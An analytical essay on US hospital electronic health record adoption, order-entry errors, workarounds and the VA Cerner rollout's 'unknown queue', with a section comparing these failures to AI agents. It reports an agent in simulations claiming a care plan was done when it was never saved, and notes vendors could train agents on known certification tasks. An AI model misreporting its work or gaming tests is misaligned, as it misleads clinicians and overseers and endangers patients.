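| Measure of adoption in 2008 | Share of hospitals |
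|---|---|
| All ten functions | 9% |
| All ten functions, allowing for errors in survey answers | up to 30% |
| Hospital says its EHR is fully installed | 17% |
| At least stage 3 on an industry scale from 0 to 7 | 42% |
| Hospital says its EHR is at least partly installed | 73% |

Comparisons that mix definitions of adoption have exaggerated the law's effect. A 2019 news report put adoption at 9% in 2008 and 72% in 2011, but the 2011 figure counted any hospital with a certified product. By the ten-function measure, adoption in 2011 was 28%.

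The rise was still large on a consistent measure, with Jiang and colleagues finding that the share of hospitals with a basic EHR went from 6.6% in 2009 to 81.2% in 2019. Some of the fastest growth was in the functions doctors use most directly. Fewer than 20% of hospitals had electronic physicians' notes or drug orders in 2009, and about 90% or more had them ten years later. In 2008, hospitals had mostly left these two functions until last, so the program hurried hospitals through the part of the change they had found hardest.

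Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha estimated the law's effect by comparing hospitals that were eligible for its payments with hospitals that were not. Their 2017 study, summarized in the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017), followed 4,268 eligible and 851 ineligible hospitals from 2008 to 2015. Adoption among eligible hospitals rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments and by 14.2 points a year afterward. Among ineligible hospitals, the yearly increase went from 0.1 points to 3.3. The yearly increase therefore grew by 11.0 points among eligible hospitals and 3.2 among the others, so the law's estimated effect was about 8 points a year.

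On these figures, adoption among eligible hospitals would have risen by about 6.4 percentage points a year without the payments. The law would account for about 39 of the 71 points gained over five years, or 55%.

The estimate assumes that adoption would have sped up equally in both groups without the law, which is doubtful because psychiatric hospitals operate differently from general ones. Eligible hospitals were already adopting EHRs faster and might have pulled further ahead anyway, which would make the estimate too high. It would be too low if the law also led hospitals it didn't pay to adopt EHRs. According to the trade magazine Healthcare Innovation, Adler-Milstein and Jha thought that a sense that EHRs were inevitable had helped. A federal program of this size surely added to that sense. Earlier studies of outpatient departments had found no effect from the payments.

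The main defence of the law is that hospitals were making little progress towards electronic records without it, which Ford and colleagues' forecast supports. The Commonwealth Fund summary cites evidence that order entry can cut serious medication errors by 55%, so each year of delay also meant injuries that a good system would have prevented. Adler-Milstein conceded in 2017 that the money might not yet feel well spent, but expected that it would in another decade, as people improved the systems.

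The phrase "a good system" is the weak point in this defence. Sceptics quoted by IEEE Spectrum doubted that ordinary hospitals could quickly match the early adopters, who had spent decades perfecting their own software. Ford and colleagues had also warned that adoption was slow because the products were hard to use, hard to connect to older systems and prone to failed installations, and that incentives would not fix this. They were quite wrong to expect incentives to add adoptions only "at the margin", but their complaint about the products held up better.

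### Buying in a hurry

In 2002, a hospital that disliked every EHR product on the market could wait for a better one, but after 2009 waiting meant giving up millions of dollars and eventually paying a penalty. EHR companies had been earning about $2 billion a year. Vendors knew hospitals were under this pressure, and IEEE Spectrum describes a rush of new companies selling to buyers who knew little about software. In 2013 RAND observed that few other service industries had faced such strong incentives to adopt one specific technology, and that this one had "not yet matured".

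Hospitals' choices of system were also hard to reverse. Jiang and colleagues found that by early 2020 six vendors served 90% of hospitals, and only about 12% of hospitals were considering a significant change of vendor. More than half of hospitals said the cost of maintaining and updating their system was a major challenge.

One vendor's case suggests that certified software did not always meet the requirements. In 2017 eClinicalWorks, one of the largest EHR companies, and some of its employees agreed to pay $155 million to settle a federal lawsuit. To be certified, the software had to be able to retrieve any drug code from a complete database. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million to Settle False Claims*, the company allegedly typed the 16 codes used in the test directly into the program instead. The government also alleged that the software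 sometimes failed to record orders for scans reliably or to check for dangerous drug interactions, that it kept an inaccurate log of what users did, and that it did not meet the requirements for moving patients' data to another vendor's system. The settlement also covered allegations that the company had paid customers to promote the product. No court found the company liable.

The case began with a whistleblower rather than the certifiers. Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for New York City's health care agency, sued in 2015, four years after the first payments. A whistleblower lawyer told Healthcare Dive that this was the first time the government had held an EHR vendor accountable for failing federal standards. The company also accepted five years of oversight. It had to hire an independent body to review its software quality, tell customers promptly about safety problems,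 and let them move their data elsewhere without a penalty. The government would have done well to set these conditions before it started paying.

The same trick is easier with an AI agent. A vendor that knows the test tasks can train the agent on them, and a reviewer would find nothing in the code like the 16 suspicious lines.

### Subsidies then, competition now

Subsidies and penalties drove so much of this adoption that the EHR years are weak evidence about whether competition causes haste, and some of that evidence suggests it doesn't. For most of the decade before 2009, hospitals faced public anger, a threat from large employers and the example of admired early adopters, yet very few fully installed order entry.

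However, order entry was expensive, and doctors hated it. A hospital might adopt an AI tool under much weaker pressure if the tool comes with its existing EHR and saves doctors work. Doctors' resistance in the early 2000s slowed a useful technology, but it also stopped some hospitals from launching systems that were not ready. An agent that takes over work nobody wants to do will probably meet far less resistance.

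## How electronic records disrupted clinical work and harmed patients

Doctors who resisted order entry complained mainly about the time it took, but the software also created new ways to harm patients. *Situational (Un)Awareness* (Abramson and Kaushal, 2011) describes a 75-year-old man who arrived at a hospital one Tuesday evening with a dangerous infection of the bile duct. At 8 p.m. a doctor ordered intravenous antibiotics every six hours. The software scheduled the first dose for midnight, the next standard time for giving drugs. The pharmacist thought four hours was too long to wait and changed the time to 9 p.m., but did not notice that the software had set the dose for 9 p.m. on Wednesday. Nurses on two shifts looked after the man without asking why he was getting no antibiotics. On rounds on Wednesday morning, the senior doctor found out that he had not received any.

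If the pharmacist had written "9 p.m." on a paper order that evening, any nurse would have taken it to mean the same night. The computer had not crashed and held a valid order, so nobody had an obvious reason to check again. The admitting doctor and the pharmacist both assumed the man had received the drug.

### Errors that order entry made easier

The best-known study of such errors began when Ross Koppel, a sociologist, was interviewing doctors in training at a large teaching hospital about stress and prescribing mistakes, and the order-entry software emerged as a cause. In 2005, *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*, by Koppel, Metlay and colleagues, described 22 ways in which the software made errors more likely. The researchers had held five focus groups and 32 interviews, followed doctors and nurses on the wards, and surveyed 261 doctors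 in training, almost 90% of those who regularly ordered drugs there. Ten of the problems arose because information was scattered across unconnected systems, and the other 12 because the software's rules did not match the way people worked.

Some patients had gaps in antibiotic treatment because renewal reminders stayed on paper after ordering moved to the computer. To discourage misuse, the hospital generally approved antibiotics for three days at a time. On the second day, staff put a sticker on the patient's paper chart to remind the doctor to ask for a renewal. Doctors ordering on the computer often missed the sticker, and the software didn't remind them. If nobody asked for a renewal, the treatment lapsed until somebody noticed. Some gaps went on indefinitely because people who noticed couldn't tell whether a colleague had stopped the drug on purpose.

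The software did not suit the way hospitals handled surgery. When a patient went into surgery, it cancelled all of the patient's drug orders. The surgeon then entered new ones, but the software held these as "suspended" and did not send them to the pharmacy. A nurse in the recovery room had to activate them, and the pharmacy still sent nothing until a doctor went back into the system and reactivated each drug separately. Surgical residents said they sometimes overlooked this last step. If the recovery room forgot to log the patient out, the software still listed the patient as being in recovery and suspended new orders, even if the doctor entering them was standing beside the patient on the ward.

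Other errors had simpler causes. The screen listed the doses that the pharmacy stocked, so a doctor who didn't know a drug might order a single 10 mg unit when the usual dose was 20 or 30 mg. Doctors had to order drugs that weren't on the hospital's standard list on a separate part of the screen. One patient needed such a drug to prevent organ rejection, but the order never reached the pharmacy, and the patient went without the drug for six days.

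The survey asked how often doctors had met some of these problems in the previous three months.

| Problem | At least once | A few times a week or more |
|---|---|---|
| Used the screen to judge the range of doses for an unfamiliar drug | 82% | 41% |
| Saw a gap in antibiotics because of a late renewal | 83% | 40% |
| Took hours to cancel a drug because the display was fragmented | 51% | 22% |
| Could not quickly tell which patient an order was for | 55% | 23% |
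| Was unsure what drugs a patient was taking | 72% | 46% |
| Delayed an order because the system was down | 84% | 47% |
| Had trouble specifying a drug or ordering one off the standard list | 92% | 55% |

In their abstract, Koppel and colleagues wrote that three-quarters of the doctors had observed each of these risks, which slightly overstates the results, since the figures range from 51% to 92%. More importantly, the doctors were reporting risks rather than injuries, and the hospital's pharmacists reviewed every order and rejected about 4% of them. Paper orders had also caused many errors, and Koppel and colleagues did not compare the hospital with one that used paper.

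American Medical News (2005) reported that supporters of order entry quickly objected to the study because they feared hospitals would use it as a reason to delay adopting the systems. They pointed out that the software dated from the late 1960s and that Koppel had studied a single hospital, which no longer used it. Even AHRQ, the federal agency that funded the research, warned that one hospital and one product might not represent the industry. Koppel and colleagues had already addressed the concern about the product. It had held as much as 60% of the market, and they saw no reason to think it was worse than its competitors.

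The software's age weakens the study as evidence about small fonts and confusing screens, but it matters much less for the antibiotic gaps, which arose because the reminder was in one place and the order in another. Hospitals still make this mistake with modern software. *Data migration, validation and implementation of a new laboratory information system* describes an academic pathology department that switched to new software on November 30, 2024. The hospital postponed testing the connection between the ordering and laboratory systems until after the switch. Tests disappeared from the queue, staff failed to collect specimens, and nurses struggled with the ordering screens. Somebody entered a single description for a whole set of prostate biopsies, which risked losing track of where in the prostate each sample came from.

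### Nine kinds of side effect

Another team studied five hospitals that had successfully adopted order entry. Campbell, Sittig and colleagues (2006), in *Types of Unintended Consequences Related to Computerized Provider Order Entry*, sorted 79 examples of unwelcome effects into groups, then revised the groups to fit another 245 examples from their fieldwork. This produced nine types. Ash, Sittig and colleagues (2007), from the same team, telephoned 176 hospitals for *The Extent and Importance of Unintended Consequences* to ask how much each type mattered. The table lists the types in order of how often they appeared in the fieldwork.

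| Type | What it looks like | Hospitals calling it moderately to very important |
|---|---|---|
| More or new work | Doctors spend extra time entering required information and answering alerts | 72% |
| Poor fit with workflow | The software imposes steps in an order that does not suit the work | 88% |
| Never-ending demands | The system keeps needing new equipment, training and maintenance | 82% |
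| Persistent paper | Staff go on using paper for temporary notes | not asked |
| Changed communication | People assume that the right person will see and act on what they enter | 84% |
| Negative emotions | Users become frustrated or angry | 80% |
| New kinds of error | A doctor clicks on the name or drug next to the right one | 47% |
| Shifts in power | Doctors lose autonomy to nurses, administrators and IT staff | 36% |
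| Overdependence | Work falls apart when the system goes down | 83% |

Ash and colleagues describe an "illusion of communication", which is what went wrong for the man with the infected bile duct. Before order entry, a doctor with an urgent order had good reason to find the nurse and tell her about it. Once the order was in the computer, that conversation seemed unnecessary. About half of the hospitals' comments on the overall effect said that order entry had cut the need to clarify orders, and the other half said that people no longer talked to each other enough.

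The risk of depending too heavily on electronic records is easy to underestimate until the system fails. Healthcare Dive reports that 59% of hospitals in a survey by the federal health department's inspector general had an unplanned EHR outage in 2014, and about a quarter of those hospitals delayed patients' care as a result. Some of the hospitals that Ash and colleagues phoned had staff who had never worked with the paper backup.

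The survey mostly reached IT staff with clinical backgrounds. Ash and colleagues acknowledge that these people tended to believe in order entry and may not have recognized their own gain in power. They rated power shifts and new errors as the least important types, so the 47% for new errors is probably too low. The ratings were not related to how long a hospital had used order entry. This gives some reason to doubt that such problems fade, although the survey compared hospitals at one moment rather than following them over time.

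### Workarounds

A doctor who can't do something the approved way while a patient is waiting will usually find another way. *Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage* (Blijleven, Koelemeijer and colleagues, 2017) identified 15 reasons for such workarounds at a large Dutch university hospital, which had installed its EHR in 2015 and no longer accepted paper orders. The researchers filmed the screens of 47 doctors, nurses and clerks for about 200 hours in all and interviewed them afterward. Some staff didn't know how to use a function, others were avoiding a slow or awkward one, and some wanted to look at the patient instead of the screen.

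Workarounds that helped the clinicians who used them often caused problems for others. Doctors and nurses typed important facts into the field for discharge criteria because colleagues would see it as soon as they opened a patient's record. Those facts disappeared when the patient was next admitted and another clinician filled in the actual discharge criteria. Other doctors discovered that they could add notes beside patients' names through a hidden field that the vendor had built for newborn intensive care. The practice spread quickly to other departments, and the newborn unit complained that they were polluting its records.

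Nearly everyone Blijleven and colleagues observed wrote new notes by copying and editing old ones, because the official template was cluttered and in the wrong order. One patient accumulated more than 25 notes in a week, and the doctor feared that important information was getting lost. The software required a new do-not-resuscitate order at every admission, and some patients came back every week, so some staff did not renew the orders. When the software required an answer that nobody knew, staff typed an "x" to get past it.

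A few workarounds made care safer. One doctor who was unsure about an order for an allergy test asked a colleague to check it. That delayed the patient's appointment but reduced the risk of a mistake.

The larger problem is that workarounds hide faults. Staff at the Dutch hospital knew that some ready-made sets of orders contained mistakes, and they corrected them by hand each time. This protected only the patients of staff who knew about the mistakes. *Workarounds in Electronic Health Record Systems* (Blijleven, Hoxha and Jaspers, 2022) reviewed 62 studies and added seven more reasons for workarounds, including distrust. Staff who doubted that the new system's data were complete kept relying on the old system.

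Workarounds can also leave a record that looks complete but is wrong. At the hospital Koppel studied, a nurse had to find a computer, log on and locate the patient to record each dose. Nurses said they recorded up to 60% of their doses later, some at the end of the shift. Doctors who needed to know exactly when a patient had received a drug asked the nurse.

### Alert fatigue

Software that checks orders can warn doctors about allergies, drug interactions and unusual doses. Most of the warnings don't matter for the patient concerned, so doctors get used to dismissing them and eventually dismiss one that does. Abramson and Kaushal cite research in which doctors overrode as many as 96% of alerts.

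Even that figure doesn't prove that doctors miss important warnings. If 97 of every 100 warnings are irrelevant, a doctor who overrides 96 could still be heeding all three that matter. But doctors would be spending most of their attention on false alarms, and they probably wouldn't read the ninety-seventh warning as carefully as the first. Bad timing can make this worse. Koppel and colleagues studied software that displayed a patient's allergies only after the doctor had ordered the drug. Some doctors scrolled past the warnings and relied on pharmacists to catch any problem. Blijleven and colleagues mention doctors who deliberately ordered the wrong drug so that the software would suggest the right one.

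Abramson and Kaushal think an alert might have prevented the delay in treating the man with the infected bile duct, since doctors rarely order an antibiotic more than 24 hours ahead. They are probably right. But almost anyone who investigates an accident can think of an alert that would have prevented it, and each alert a hospital adds makes the others easier to ignore.

### Deaths at three children's hospitals

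In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) studied 1,942 children whom other hospitals had transferred to a children's hospital in Pittsburgh for specialized care. The hospital had adopted computerized order entry in response to *To Err Is Human* and the Leapfrog Group, and installed it throughout the building in six days. Mortality rose after the installation, although the researchers had expected to find that the system saved lives.

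In the 13 months before the change, 39 of 1,394 transferred children (2.80%) died. In the five months afterward, 36 of 548 (6.57%) died, roughly 21 more than expected at the earlier rate. Han and colleagues adjusted for other factors that affect a child's chance of dying and found that the odds of death were 3.28 times as high after the change (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55), compared with 2.44 times as high in the raw counts. If the later children had simply been sicker on the measured factors, the adjustment would have lowered the ratio.

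Han and colleagues discuss two suspected causes. Entering an order took longer than writing one by hand, and the new procedures disrupted the team's work. Even a few minutes' delay could matter because many of these children needed treatment immediately.

Seattle's children's hospital then installed the same product. Before the launch, its leaders met with Pittsburgh's to work out what had gone wrong there. According to Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg (2006), in *Computerized provider order entry implementation*, the Seattle hospital prepared standard sets of orders so that doctors could order a common group of treatments quickly. It kept a way to get drugs in an emergency without using the software, and it told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. In the 13 months after the launch, mortality in the intensive care unit did not change. Longhurst and colleagues reported in 2010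 that hospital-wide deaths fell at a third children's hospital, at Stanford, after it introduced order entry.

None of the three studies had a comparison hospital, so none can show that order entry caused the change, or lack of change, in deaths. Children's illnesses are seasonal, and the Pittsburgh study compared the 13 months before the launch with only the five months after it. Something else may also have changed at the same hospital around the same time. The published evidence is also skewed, because hospitals usually don't write a paper when deaths change little.

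Seattle's result is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose a unit treats 1,000 children before a launch and 1,000 after, and the launch raises the true death rate from 4% to 5%, or ten more deaths. A standard statistical test would miss that increase about four times in five. Del Beccaro and colleagues also studied children in intensive care, whereas Han and colleagues studied children transferred from other hospitals, who are most exposed to delays in starting treatment.

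The two results are still worth comparing because both hospitals used the same software. The Seattle team credited its success to lessons from Pittsburgh. The simplest explanation is that the six-day rollout and the lack of an emergency route caused much of the harm in Pittsburgh, and that a hospital could avoid it by preparing. Chance and differences between the patients could explain some of the gap, but an administrator planning a launch in 2006 would have been unwise to rely on that. The studies did justify counting deaths as well as medication errors after a launch, as Han and colleagues recommended.

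### What larger studies found

Several groups have since compared many hospitals at once. Barnett, Mehrotra and Jena (2016) studied 17 US hospitals that had each switched to a new EHR on a single day, along with 399 other hospitals in the same regions. Among Medicare patients, they found no significant change in deaths, readmissions or safety problems from the 90 days before each switch to the 90 days after, relative to the other hospitals. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the study excluded hospitals with staggered rollouts, so it covers the abrupt launches that ought to be the most dangerous.

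The comparison hospitals account for seasons and national trends, so this is much better evidence than a single hospital's before-and-after figures. But an average can hide one bad launch. Unadjusted 30-day mortality rose from 6.74% to 7.15% at the hospitals that switched. If mortality had doubled at one of 17 equally large hospitals and stayed the same at the other 16, the average would have risen from 6.74% to 7.14%. There is no sign that this happened, but a hospital considering a launch cares about its chance of being the exception, which the average doesn't show. Medicare patients are also mostly over 65, so the study provides little evidence about children.

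Over longer periods, the average effect looks slightly positive. Lee, Kuo and Goodwin (2013), in *The effect of electronic medical record adoption on outcomes in US hospitals*, compared 425 hospitals that adopted a basic system between 2002 and 2005 with 283 that did not. Deaths within 30 days fell from 13.58% to 12.94% at the adopters and from 13.96% to 13.51% at the others, so the adopters improved by about 0.18 percentage points more. However, the adopters' readmission rate ended up 0.19 points higher than it would have been if it had changed by the same amount as the other hospitals' rate. The improvement in mortality came from medical patients, while surgical patients did worse on the same measure. The comparison left out the year of adoption, which is when the problems in Pittsburgh occurred.

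Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein (2018) studied whether electronic record systems get safer with age. Dworetzky (2018), in *Switch to electronic health records tied to fewer hospital deaths*, reports their results for patients over 65 at 3,249 hospitals over five years. A hospital's death rate was 0.11 percentage points higher for each electronic function it already had at the start, such as medication lists or computerized prescribing. Each of those functions was then associated with a yearly fall of 0.09 points, so the disadvantage would disappear in a little over a year. Each function added during the study was associated with a fall of 0.21 points.

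The figures don't quite fit Dworetzky's account of a transition that raises deaths before it lowers them. The higher death rate was at hospitals that had installed their functions before the study began, and it may only mean that early adopters treated sicker patients. If installing a function were itself dangerous, we would expect newly added functions to be associated with higher mortality, but they were associated with the largest fall. The finding that established systems were associated with falling mortality is better supported, though hospitals that run their software well probably do other things well too.

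*Effect of electronic records on mortality* (Bogale, Derseh and colleagues, 2024) pooled 42 studies from several countries. Patients treated with electronic records had 0.94 times the odds of dying, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.89 to 0.99. If 50 in 1,000 patients would otherwise die, that means about 47 deaths instead. This small benefit is rather uncertain because the studies' results varied a good deal, and the systems they covered ranged from full record systems to patient websites and single alerts. Only four of the 54 papers in the wider review were randomized trials. The review's abstract and main text also give different counts of the studies that found a fall in deaths.

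Only two of the 54 papers, Han's and a US trial of an automatic alert for patients with kidney injury, reported more deaths. A small average benefit is compatible with serious harm at one hospital, so it doesn't show that a particular launch was safe.

### Why the count of injuries is too low

Hospitals learn about much of this harm from voluntary staff reports. In *Classification of Electronic Health Record–Related Patient Safety Incidents*, Palojoki, Saranto and colleagues (2021) read all such reports, except psychiatric ones, from 12 specialties at a Finnish university hospital that was replacing one EHR with another. Reports concerning the EHR rose from 82 in the six months before the launch to 501 in the six months after it began. The largest group involved transferring data between systems, followed by problems with the medication section. The hospital had been paperless since 2007,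 so these problems came from changing software among staff who were already used to working on computers.

Reports about everything other than the EHR fell over the same period, from 493 to 410. This is probably because busy staff had time for only so many reports and wrote more of them about the new software, though other problems may have become rarer. The rise in EHR reports is also hard to interpret, because people look harder for faults in something new. The researchers had to set aside 74 of the 501 reports because they contained too little information to classify.

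Counts of safety reports involving EHRs depend heavily on how researchers search. Howe and colleagues (2018) searched about 1.7 million safety reports from US hospitals and other providers for those that named an EHR vendor or product and described possible harm. They found 1,956, or about one in 900. In Finland, where experts read every report, the share was one in seven even before the new system arrived. The two studies counted different things, and the American one included only reports that described possible harm. But most nurses who report a missed dose probably don't name the EHR vendor or product, so the American figure is best read as a minimum.

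Many errors are never reported. If an antibiotic lapses and everyone thinks a colleague stopped it on purpose, nobody files a report. Koppel and colleagues suggest other reasons hospitals had overlooked the problems: medical staff are trained to solve a difficulty and move on, managers tend to blame poor training or staff who won't follow the rules, and doctors in training have low status. Wrong-patient errors are especially easy to record as carelessness. In *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a recent survey of Swiss physicians, one doctor clicked on a new patient's name but kept working in the previous patient's record without realizing it. The Swiss doctors also described crashes that delayed operations by up to 90 minutes, and an emergency in which the blood-ordering software failed and the patient had to receive uncrossmatched O-negative blood.

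The weakness of voluntary reporting is one reason to test systems directly with simulated orders. It also helps explain how the Department of Veterans Affairs lost track of thousands of orders before it understood the problem.

### Which of these problems AI agents could share

Researchers have not yet studied AI agents on hospital wards the way Koppel studied order entry, so any comparison has to be based on how the errors happen. The illusion of communication should carry over easily. A doctor who asks an agent to arrange an urgent referral, and is told it has done so, has even less reason to phone the specialist than one who typed the order. An order-entry system at least kept what the doctor had entered, and someone who looked could find the antibiotic listed with Wednesday's date. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, an agent reported that it had completed a care plan, but the software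 had never saved it.

That report was also a workaround for a form that kept rejecting the agent's date. The Dutch staff who typed an "x" in a compulsory field did much the same thing, but they knew they had done it, and a colleague could ask them about it the next day.

Workarounds also create a problem for AI agents that rely on the record. Doctors at Koppel's hospital knew not to trust the times that nurses had entered for drug doses. An agent that adjusts doses using those times would lack this information unless someone had supplied it. Without similar guidance, it could miss important facts in the discharge field or an allergy recorded only in an old progress note. Hospitals have been able to run on unreliable records partly because experienced staff know where the records are unreliable, but few of them have written this down.

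Having a person approve an agent's actions is a common way to make it safer, but it can cause alert fatigue, because an approval request is much like an alert. If 97 in 100 requests are fine, people will learn to click "approve", just as doctors learned to override warnings. The problem may be worse with agents, because a drug alert identifies the danger, while an approval request may only describe what the agent intends to do, so the reviewer has to find the danger. Pharmacists rejected about 4% of the orders at Koppel's hospital, which suggests that checking by specialists can work when it is their job and they have the time. It is likely to work less well when a doctor approves an agent's work between patients.

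Errors that depend on menus should matter less with AI agents. *Unintended Consequences of CPOE* (Wears, 2016) describes common design flaws in the lists from which doctors pick an order. In one case from the article, retold by Fierce Healthcare, an inexperienced doctor wanted her patient to drink a contrast dye, which she ordered separately, so she chose a scan "with contrast" from a long drop-down list. The list entry meant an injection. An agent that takes the request in plain words could ask her whether she meant a drink or an injection. An agent that sends orders directly to the pharmacy's database can't click on the line below the right one, and a crowded display can't lead it to mistake a stocked dose for the usual one.

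Many agents now operate the same screens that people use, as GPT-5.4 did when Bedi and colleagues tested it on copies of hospital and insurance software. These agents face the same long lists and the same forms that lack the dose a patient needs. They will also enter orders much faster than a doctor does, so a confusing menu that used to lead to one wrong scan a month could lead to several a day.

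## The Veterans Affairs record system from 2018 to 2026

A confusing menu also caused the best-documented harm in one of the largest American rollouts of electronic records. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) treats more than nine million veterans. In May 2018 it signed a $10 billion contract with Cerner, an EHR company that Oracle bought in 2022, to replace software its hospitals had used since the 1980s. VA's own Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, both audited the project. Their auditors recorded what VA knew at the time, whereas most research on EHRs starts after the launch, so researchers have to guess what the hospital knew beforehand.

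VA had good reasons to replace its old record system, VistA. It was running about 130 versions of VistA, according to GAO's *Electronic Health Record Modernization* (2023), and the system was expensive to maintain and bad at exchanging records with other organizations. *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* (Harris, 2026), GAO's testimony to Congress, reports that VA had abandoned three earlier attempts to modernize VistA since 2001. In 2017 VA chose Cerner because the military was already installing Cerner's software, and a shared system would let service members' records follow them into VA care. The pressure to hurry came mostly from VA's own timetable, since no rival was about to launch first.

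### What VA knew before the launch

VA planned to go live first at the Mann-Grandstaff medical center in Spokane, Washington, on March 28, 2020. By July 2019 VA and Cerner knew that some of the software would not be ready. They decided to launch with 232 functions, add 57 about six months later and supply another 18 at an unspecified date.

VA OIG's *Review of Access to Care and Capabilities during VA's Transition* (2020) found that the Spokane hospital needed 51 of the 57 postponed functions. One of them was online prescription refills, the most popular way for patients to refill. Staff drew up 84 workarounds for 62 missing functions that they rated a moderate or high risk, though the 62 include some double counting because two departments might each have to plan for the same gap. VA's larger Puget Sound health system saw the same list and postponed its own launch until the missing functions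 were ready, but Spokane's leaders kept to their date. People at the hospital told the inspectors that VA should have delayed the launch instead of changing the software to meet the date.

The hospital's leaders also planned for productivity to fall by 30% for one to two years, because military colleagues in Spokane who had switched to Cerner in 2017 were still 30% less productive 18 months later. They meant to cope by filling 108 extra positions and sending more patients to outside doctors. By February 2020 they had filled 48.5 of the positions. The regional office, which was short of money, had wanted the hospital to cut 88 positions, and hiring had stopped for about six months in 2019. Sending more patients to outside doctors also looked unpromising, because in January 2020 the hospital already had 21,155 open outside referrals, and those patients had been waiting an average of 56 days.

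VA postponed the launch in February 2020, six weeks before the planned date, because the system was only 75% to 80% ready. In April, VA OIG warned that launching later with the same gaps would still put patients at significant risk, and recommended that VA reconsider its timetable. VA agreed in principle. The system went live at the hospital on October 24, 2020, during the pandemic, and VA was still adding functions there the following July.

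The extra seven months must have closed some of the gaps, but the deployment still looks premature given what VA knew in 2020. Its plan for keeping patients safe relied on dozens of untried workarounds, staff it had been slow to hire and outside doctors who were already fully booked.

### How the orders disappeared

The worst problem was not on the list of 62. It came from a function that was present and worked as Cerner had designed it. VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue* (2022) gives the sequence:

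1. A clinician entered an order, for example for a follow-up visit, and had to pick a location from a drop-down list.
2. The list showed every location at the facility, including those that Cerner had not linked to that kind of order.
3. If the clinician picked an unlinked location and signed, the software accepted the order as successful and gave no warning.
4. The software had nowhere to deliver the order, so it put it in a list called the "unknown queue". The clinic, laboratory or X-ray department never received it.
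5. Hospital staff could not see the queue. A Cerner employee had to send them a report of its contents, and they then had to cancel and re-enter each order.

This was a silent failure. One VA leader compared the new system to a post office that stuffs undeliverable mail behind a bush. The old software, VistA, had prevented this by alerting clinicians to an invalid order and not letting them sign it.

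Patients noticed the problem first, when some asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. Four days after the launch, a radiology technician reported the missing orders, and the next day Cerner's staff found more than 2,000 of them. These dated from the changeover, when staff had to re-enter open radiology orders from the old system by hand. By the end of June 2021, the software had failed to deliver 8,531 radiology orders and 2,512 orders for other services.

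Cerner's customers had been discussing the queue on a company help forum since at least 2014, and a Cerner leader told the inspectors that every client had one. The inspectors found no evidence that the company gave VA usable information about it before the launch.

Checking the menu against the list of linked locations would have exposed every bad option before any patient was involved, and Cerner eventually removed those options. A hospital cannot check an AI agent this way, because nobody can list in advance all the ways it might misdirect a referral.

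### What happened to the patients

In June 2021 VA began reviewing lost orders to see whether the delays had hurt anyone. Reviewers made 1,286 assessments and identified 149 adverse events.

| Harm | VA's definition | Events | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Permanent loss of function, disfigurement, or a need for surgery or inpatient care | 2 | A psychiatrist ordered a visit in four weeks for a homeless veteran with a recent positive screen for suicide risk. Nobody scheduled it. Six weeks after the first visit, the veteran called a crisis line with a plan to use a razor, and went into a psychiatric unit. |
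| Moderate | A longer hospital stay or a higher level of care | 52 | A veteran with swollen legs never got an appointment to be fitted for compression stockings, and needed urgent care months later. |
| Minor | No injury, longer stay or higher level of care | 95 | A veteran with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for an appointment about treatment. |

By VA's definition, almost two-thirds of these events involved no injury. But the word "minor" may understate the harm when a disease develops slowly. When the veteran with diabetes saw a new doctor in April 2022, the doctor also diagnosed chronic kidney disease caused by the diabetes, and nobody can tell whether an earlier appointment would have prevented it.

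VA staff found harm in 11.6% of the cases they assessed, and VA OIG did not independently check VA's data. The rate does not apply to all 11,000 orders, because losing some of them, such as an X-ray request for a patient who had already had the X-ray, does little damage.

The repairs also took staff away from patients. Clinicians spent more than 450 hours on the first two rounds of review, and a hospital leader estimated that staff spent 597 hours finishing the work. Monitoring the queue took another 165 hours in the six months to May 2022.

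### The fixes and the argument over them

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 28, 2020 | A technician reports missing orders, four days after the launch |
| May 2021 | A VA patient safety team goes to Spokane and identifies 60 safety concerns |
| September 2021 | Cerner finishes removing unlinked locations from the menu |
| February 2022 | Cerner adds a warning for clinicians |
| March 2022 | VA staff can list the orders in the queue themselves |
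| May 16, 2022 | Inspectors find 206 orders in the queue |
| June 23, 2022 | Inspectors find 522 orders in the queue |

On June 23, the head of VA's program office told the inspectors that work on the queue was complete and that it held 28 orders on average. The inspectors had checked that morning and found 522, spread across six medical centers. Both figures could be right. VA's deputy secretary, Donald Remy, wrote that 28 was Spokane's average for May, down from 1,221 in December 2020, and that Spokane had only five on the day of the meeting. If so, the fixes had worked well in Spokane, and almost all of the remaining orders were stuck at other hospitals. Spokane had received the most help, so its numbers alone would have made the problem look solved.

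Remy accepted the inspectors' two recommendations but disputed much of their account. He argued that the queue was a deliberate safety net for orders the software could not deliver. The inspectors agreed that it worked as designed and removed the word "dysfunction" from their draft, but they kept their finding that the design had harmed patients. Remy had a fair point about the queue. Hospital leaders in the Pacific Northwest wanted to keep it once they knew how to use it, since an order in a list that somebody checks every day is safer than one that vanishes. For most of the first year, though, the clinicians placing the orders did not know it existed.

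Remy also objected to counting the 8,531 radiology orders, saying they came from walk-in patients and weren't really unfilled. The inspectors replied that staff still had to deal with every one. Fewer patients were probably left waiting than the count suggests, but Remy's objection can't apply to all the orders, because the first report came about when patients asked about scans they had not had.

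Remy blamed most unfilled orders on human error, such as typing mistakes. The inspectors answered that the software had offered clinicians the wrong locations and then accepted them. Remy also wanted a comparison with unfilled orders under the old system. That would normally be a reasonable request, but the inspectors pointed out that the old system had refused invalid orders outright.

VA and Cerner never agreed on what Cerner had told VA. Remy cited minutes from January 2020 and a workshop that year. Cerner's documents named a VA leader who had supposedly approved the queue, but that leader and the leader's supervisor told the inspectors they had not heard of it before the launch. VA could not produce the email meant to record the approval.

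The inspectors criticized VA's leaders most for not acknowledging the harm. In December 2021, VA staff sent the head of the program office details of injured patients. In April 2022, that official told Congress there was no evidence that the system "has harmed any patients".

### Losing the measurements

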